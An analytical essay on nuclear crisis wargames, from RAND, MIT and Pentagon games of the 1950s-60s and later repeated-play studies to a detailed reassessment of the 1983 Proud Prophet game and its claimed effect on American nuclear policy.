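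How often players gave a reason does not show whether it was enough by itself to stop them. Deterrence was the only reason given in five games, and doubts about usefulness were the only reason in one. Reputation, ethics and precedent always appeared alongside another reason, so Ludvik argued that they might work only in combination with others.

Pauly nevertheless saw the lack of moral talk as solid evidence against a strong "nuclear taboo", the idea that leaders regard nuclear weapons as morally unusable. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because officials who want to win an argument in a government meeting may talk about costs and military effects whatever they privately feel. Emery's account of the RAND games in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* depends on people acting on moral intuitions they do not voice. Pauly's records show which arguments officials thought worth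 making to one another, and few of those were moral.

DETEX, an MIT exercise whose result Pauly coded as ambiguous, may be the most informative game in the set. Its organisers deliberately made small nuclear weapons attractive and reduced the risk of using them, but the American players still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. In other games, such as the one RAND's social scientists played in the 1950s, the rules may have produced the restraint, but the design of DETEX encouraged nuclear use.

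### Whether the players behaved as they would in a real crisis

Players in an invented crisis know that nobody will die, so they could be bolder than they would be in office. Pauly cites a remark by John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in Schelling's games, as part of the evidence that the games were realistic. During the Cuban missile crisis, McNaughton said that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". He had experienced both, so his remark is valuable evidence that they felt alike to one participant, but it doesn't show that people made the same choices in them.

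Barringer and Whaley surveyed players of MIT's games in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (1965), asking about the experience and its effects on them and having them rate gaming for various uses. Mandel thought that such studies often misused participants' reactions. Players may give the answers they think the organisers want, and after spending three days on a game they have reason to believe it was worthwhile. Averch and Lavin accepted that no game could reproduce the emotions of a real crisis.

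The effect of players' experience is also unclear. Pauly found that officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. At Yale, Mandel ran student versions of a CIA game about islands that China and Vietnam both claimed. He found that students with and without expertise produced similar results, which also resembled those of the RAND and MIT games. Both findings can be right, because Mandel was studying how players made decisions and perceived each other, and experience may matter more in decisions about whether to use a nuclear weapon.

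### The Pentagon's games about bombing North Vietnam

Most crisis games, such as RAND's series about a Soviet invasion of China, cannot be checked against events because their crises never happen. The Pentagon's 1964 SIGMA games are an exception, because the United States soon began bombing North Vietnam, as the players had discussed. According to Mandel, the conclusion from that year's games on the bombing, startling at the time, was that it would not have much effect. The participants included McNaughton, McGeorge Bundy, and Generals Curtis LeMay and Earle Wheeler.

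Sustained American bombing of North Vietnam began in March 1965 and lasted until 1968. It did not make Hanoi give up the war in the South, so the main conclusion from the games was correct.

It is unclear how much credit the method deserves for SIGMA's result. In free play, Control decides how much damage the bombs do, and the Red team decides whether to continue despite it. The result therefore shows that some people in the American government already understood how North Vietnam might respond. The game may have usefully made them work out the consequences and explain them to officials who disagreed, but a good intelligence paper might have reached the same conclusion. Judging whether such games forecast well would also require knowing how often they were wrong, and few games can be checked as SIGMA can.

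SIGMA I-64, the first of that year's games, also matched later events. Its players rejected nuclear weapons solely because they did not think them useful, and the United States did not use any in Vietnam. This match is less telling, since no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and almost any forecast of restraint would have been correct. The administration also went ahead with bombing, even if the games could be read as a warning about it.

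### Playing the same crisis many times

A single play cannot show whether a result came from the scenario, the players or luck. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) addressed this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* by giving the same invented crisis to 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", whose nuclear-armed neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

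The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group learned that it had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons. Another learned that the enemy had such a weapon to use against them. A third group was told both things, and a control group was told neither.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. The difference between the groups is the interesting part:

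| Cyber weapons in the scenario | Teams using nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|
| Only the team has one | 21% |
| Both sides have one | 11% |
| Only the enemy has one | 0% |
| Neither side has one | 0% |

These percentages represent only about ten teams in all. If half the teams had their own cyber weapon and it made no difference, the chance that all ten would have had one is about one in a thousand, so the effect is hard to dismiss as luck. The gap between 21% and 11% is much weaker evidence because it amounts to about three teams.

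Schneider and colleagues attribute the danger to overconfidence. But the players' instructions gave the weapon a high probability of success, so believing in it was not obviously a mistake. A simpler explanation is that the weapon reduced the fear of retaliation, which players in Pauly's records gave most often as their reason for restraint. Teams that were themselves vulnerable tended to become more cautious about using nuclear weapons. But some gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch or planned to automate launch, either of which could start a nuclear war by accident.

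To make the results comparable, Schneider and colleagues gave the teams no opponent and no umpires to decide the consequences of their moves. Every team got the same second scenario, whatever it had done in the first. This is a good way to study a decision at one moment in a crisis, but it cannot reproduce how Red and Blue kept reacting to each other at RAND.

Researchers can cheaply run many interactive crisis games with language models. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three models released in 2025 play 21 games against one another or against copies of themselves. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. Payne finds support for Schelling's ideas about commitment, but Gemini 3 Flash, the model that most often treated unpredictability as a strategy, won only a third of its games. The rules generally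 gave territory to whichever side escalated further, which made restraint a poor strategy. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) objects that such games provide data on models rather than people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) found that models and human players agreed on about half of 21 possible actions.

Researchers can also repeat a game that has both human players and a human opponent, though it takes far more work. *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Cancian, 2025) describes a game about a war over Taiwan in 2028, which a team from MIT and the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran 15 times. The players were members of the American national security community, with intelligence officials playing China. Some games ended in a ceasefire without nuclear use and others in global nuclear war,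 so someone who saw only one could have come away with almost any view of how such a war would go.

Seven of the China teams used nuclear weapons. The danger was clearest when a team believed its invasion was failing and gambled on nuclear weapons to rescue it. Blue's players at RAND had reasoned similarly sixty years earlier, when they chose a large escalation over defeat in Europe.

Nuclear use in seven of 15 games does not imply a 47% chance of nuclear use in a real war over Taiwan, because the players acted as military commanders and the designers had kept political considerations to a minimum. Cancian points out that real political leaders might hold their commanders back. More runs would give a more precise estimate of how often these players use nuclear weapons under these rules, but not of how often a president or a Chinese leader would.

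## Proud Prophet, the 1983 game played with real war plans

In June 1983 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, secretly took part in Proud Prophet, a war game in which he decided whether to use nuclear weapons. The National Defense University in Washington ran the game with the country's existing war plans. By the participants' account, it ended in a nuclear war that killed half a billion people. Most of the official record of how the game reached that point is still secret, so the story depends on a few people's memories.

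### Why the Pentagon held it

The Soviet Union had been rapidly modernising its conventional and nuclear forces, and the Reagan administration had too many ideas about how to respond. Paul Bracken, a political scientist and the game's chronicler, listed them in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). The United States could launch its missiles on warning of an attack, set off a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, fight a limited nuclear war or try to kill the Soviet leadership at the start. It could attack Soviet bases in the Far East, send NATO armies into Eastern Europe or get China to open a second front. Some of these ideas conflicted. For example, keeping a nuclear war limited would require someone in Moscow to agree to stop, but a strike on the leadership might kill everyone with the authority to do so.

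Limited nuclear use, meaning the use of a few nuclear weapons to make an opponent stop rather than to destroy it, was already an official idea. According to Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War*, James Schlesinger told Congress in March 1974 that the United States should be able to answer a limited attack with selected strikes. NATO's 1967 doctrine had three stages: direct defence, deliberate escalation and a general nuclear response. Deliberate escalation was supposed to make a general nuclear response unnecessary.

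In February 2026, Frank Jones, a retired Pentagon official, described the game's origins in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*. General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's director of net assessment, suggested that Weinberger form a strategy group. Weinberger set up the Strategic Concepts Development Center at the university and chose Phillip Karber, a defence analyst, to direct it. In November 1981, Thomas Schelling met Weinberger and General Jones to discuss a superpower crisis game in which both men would take part. Schelling had wanted to hold such a game under President Kennedy, but Robert McNamara opposed it.

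Senior civilians seldom join Pentagon wargames. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, notes that a colonel or someone more junior often plays their roles. Weinberger agreed to take part, but he worried that the other players would behave differently if they knew he was playing, and that a leak would alarm Moscow. Schelling had objected that presidents would feel watched if they played, and the same objection applied to a defence secretary.

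The organisers got around this by hiding the two most senior players. Karber stood in for Weinberger, and Ray Sitton, a retired air force general, stood in for General John Vessey, who had replaced General Jones as chairman. Each morning Karber briefed Weinberger and Vessey on the latest situation, in person or by secure telephone, and they decided what to do. This removed the audience but left Weinberger to learn about the war mostly from Karber.

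### What the official report supports

The university dated its after-action report January 1984, and the Pentagon released a censored version in December 2012. The readable parts describe a game of more than 200 people, with twelve days of play over seven weeks and the main play from 13 to 24 June. The players were meant to practise making decisions while a threat was still ambiguous, learn what might trigger a war, look for chances to end one, and explore the risks and benefits of escalating with conventional forces. The censors blacked out the course of play and most of the findings, and a disclaimer describes the conclusions as tentative.

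The most famous details therefore come from elsewhere:

| Detail | Source |
|---|---|
| Size, dates, objectives and Red's strategic plan | After-action report |
| Weinberger and Vessey deciding through stand-ins | Bracken and Karber |
| The sequence of nuclear strikes | Karber, in a 2022 interview, and the journalist William Langewiesche, in *The New York Times*, in 2024 |
| Half a billion dead | Bracken |

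Popular accounts often mix these up. A web page called *Proud Prophet* presents the list of destroyed cities and the half a billion dead as a quotation from the after-action report. The National Interest's *Could America Really Win a "Limited" Nuclear War?* says the administration launched the game to test the "Madman Theory", the idea that a leader can frighten opponents by seeming irrational, but the readable objectives include nothing like that.

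A more important error is the claim that the war was fought many times. The blog post *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end* quotes a 2024 book by Annie Jacobsen, in which the players go through many scenarios, all ending in total war. The readable text of the official report shows a single chronology.

On the official evidence, Proud Prophet was one game, and the number of games greatly affects how strongly the results support a view. Suppose one person thinks a limited nuclear exchange would get out of control nine times in ten, and another thinks three times in ten. Even a perfectly realistic game in which that happened would favour the first person's view by only three to one. Five such games, played independently, would favour it by 3⁵, or 243 to one.

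Writers also credit the game to different people. According to the Hoover Institution's archive record, the National Defense University ran it, and Karber's centre fed Weinberger's concerns into the scenario and design. Schelling supplied the idea and helped with the design, and Frank Jones names him as the director of Control, the team of umpires. Calling it "Schelling's game" gives him too much of the credit, because it was the university's game and Karber did much of the work of creating and running it.

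### From a biological attack to general nuclear war

In Karber's and Langewiesche's accounts, Red began by attacking Bonn, the West German capital, with a biological agent. The attack was covert, presumably to confuse NATO's governments before they knew they were at war. NATO took four days to work out who was responsible, then moved its forces into defensive positions along the West German border.

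Red and its allies invaded soon afterwards. NATO held in the centre and south but struggled in the north. NATO aircraft were attacking Soviet tanks, so Red used chemical weapons against their air bases to reduce the number of flights. Red's forces then began to break through.

Weinberger responded with eleven nuclear artillery shells, each of less than a kiloton (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15). Blue wanted to stop the breakthrough, and American planners had assumed that a limited strike would also persuade Soviet leaders to accept a ceasefire. The shells stabilised the front for a while, but Red fired nuclear artillery back to keep NATO's reinforcements from reaching the fighting.

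Both sides at first kept their nuclear strikes close to the front, and it looked as if restraint might hold. But each had a good military reason to strike further back, because reinforcements and aircraft depend on ports, bridges and air bases that artillery cannot hit. Blue and Red moved on to aircraft and missiles with much larger warheads, and did enormous damage in Western and Central Europe, especially in Poland. They used a hotline to explain that their aims were limited, but neither side trusted what the other said.

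They then used strategic nuclear weapons, still against military targets. This might have signalled restraint, but many targets were near cities, and the weapons destroyed both. London, Paris and every major city in Germany and Poland were soon in ruins, and the war had spread to Hawaii, Alaska and American allies in Asia.

Frank Jones's account includes strikes on a naval base at Baltiysk and an air base near Kaliningrad, both in the European part of the Soviet Union, so his statement that this region remained untouched at this stage cannot be literally true. Blue may have considered striking two bases on the Baltic coast a modest step, but the Soviet government could easily have seen it as a nuclear attack on its homeland.

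Blue had now gone through the first two stages of NATO's doctrine, and Weinberger ordered the third. This was the general nuclear response, which the doctrine called the ultimate deterrent. It meant massive strikes on Soviet nuclear forces and other military targets, and on cities and industry "as required". Bracken puts the dead at half a billion, with at least as many more dying later from radiation and starvation.

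### What the ending is evidence of

Bracken and Karber concluded that Soviet leaders would retaliate massively after a limited strike rather than accept the ceasefire that American planners had assumed. The step-by-step account of the game does not quite fit this conclusion. Red answered the first shells with shells of its own, and Weinberger gave the order for the general nuclear response. In that account, most of the steps were fairly small and had a military purpose, and the players never found a place to stop.

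Schelling's theory of focal points would predict this. Once both sides have given up the obvious limit of no nuclear weapons, it is much harder to agree on a limit such as "only near the front", particularly when keeping to it means letting the enemy's reinforcements through. Military Strategy Magazine describes a further difficulty, which the writer Fred Kaplan called an "unresolvable dilemma". A limited strike has to look limited, but it also has to frighten the opponent into changing its behaviour. Eleven small shells are easy to recognise as limited, but they may be too few and too small to frighten an opponent into ending a war.

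Red's players were Americans, mostly from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and they followed Soviet plans as American experts understood them. Frank Jones infers from Red's response that Blue misunderstood Soviet doctrine, but the game can show only that Blue's assumptions clashed with the views of the government's own Soviet specialists, who may themselves have been wrong.

Red's written strategy may even have made a ceasefire less likely. One of its fourteen principles was to use truces and peace talks for regrouping and deception. A team following this principle has no reason to treat a pause as the end of the war, and may suspect that the enemy's offers are tricks too. Soviet leaders may have thought this way, but the organisers had put the idea into the game before the fighting began.

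The 2026 interpretation in War Room emphasizes misread signals and adherence to doctrine more than the death toll. According to Frank Jones, the after-action report remarked that signals one side finds "simple and clear" are hard for the other to understand, "even in a game". Schelling had noticed the same thing in his Berlin games of 1961. This is probably the safest lesson of Proud Prophet, because it does not depend on Red resembling the Soviet leadership. On the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, *getting a message out* (2024) reviews Langewiesche's article, and a companion post points out that communications and damage reports would be much worse in a real war.

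Jones also argues that the decision-makers followed doctrine without questioning where it led. This is harder to accept as a finding about leaders, because the organisers wanted to test the existing plans and Weinberger could test them only by carrying them out. His final order shows where the plans led if followed, but it is poor evidence that he would have given the same order in a real war. Officials had mostly held back from using nuclear weapons in the games of 1958 to 1972 that Reid Pauly studied.

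Other games suggest that nuclear use need not end in general war. China teams used nuclear weapons in seven of Mark Cancian's 15 Taiwan games. By Lawyers, Guns & Money's count, three of the 15 ended in general nuclear war, so at least four of the seven stopped short of it. Three in 15 is a terrible result, and the scenario and players were different from Proud Prophet's, but these games are a reason not to treat Proud Prophet's ending as inevitable.

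### Whether the game changed American policy

Bracken makes a large claim about what happened next. He writes that Weinberger and Vessey immediately rejected many of the proposed strategies, including launching on warning and using nuclear weapons early, as irresponsible or beyond what American forces could do. By his account, senior officials stopped believing they could control nuclear escalation, Vessey spent several years revising the war plans, and the Pentagon turned to conventional forces and the rapid reinforcement of Europe.

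The game may well have shaken the two men, since Bracken was there and few people could give that order, even in play, without thinking about it afterwards. But Bracken has also given a more modest account, in which Weinberger mainly learned that the government was "woefully unprepared to deal with a crisis". That lesson could lead a defence secretary to ask for better plans for limited nuclear war rather than fewer. Most of what Weinberger and Vessey reportedly threw out had only been proposed, so rejecting it did not by itself change the plans already in force.

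Several changes that people credit to the game had started earlier. Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a shield against missiles, in March 1983, three months before the main play. He had said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In a 1982 letter to newspaper editors, Weinberger had also denied that the United States endorsed "protracted nuclear war" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2010). Interest in conventional forces also predated the game, which the organisers had set up partly to explore conventional escalation.

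The causes of what came after June 1983 are just as hard to establish. Reagan spoke more gently about the Soviet Union in the following year. But in September 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, and in November there was a war scare around Able Archer 83, a NATO nuclear exercise that people often confuse with Proud Prophet. Any or all of these could have sobered the administration.

There is also fairly good evidence that limited nuclear use survived as official policy. NATO kept its 1967 doctrine, which included deliberate escalation, until 1991. The strategist Elbridge Colby writes in *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options* that interest in more flexible nuclear options "came to fruition" under Nixon, Ford, Carter and Reagan, which suggests that Reagan's officials did not abandon the idea partway through his presidency. RAND also built an automated wargame in the 1980s, partly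 to study escalation control, according to Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline*. The wargame is weak evidence, since people may study escalation control because they have begun to doubt it.

Bracken's broad claim that belief in controlled escalation ended in 1983 is therefore probably wrong, at least as a description of official doctrine. A narrower version could still be right. Weinberger and Vessey may have lost confidence in limited nuclear war while official doctrine stayed the same, because changing it would have required the NATO allies to agree and might have looked like weakness.

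Documents could settle much of this. The most useful would be the nuclear guidance that Weinberger issued before and after June 1983, and any memorandum in which he or Vessey cited the game as a reason for changing a plan. The censored findings would show what the organisers told the two men. Weinberger died in 2006, and Lawyers, Guns & Money notes that getting his papers would require freedom-of-information requests, which can be very slow.
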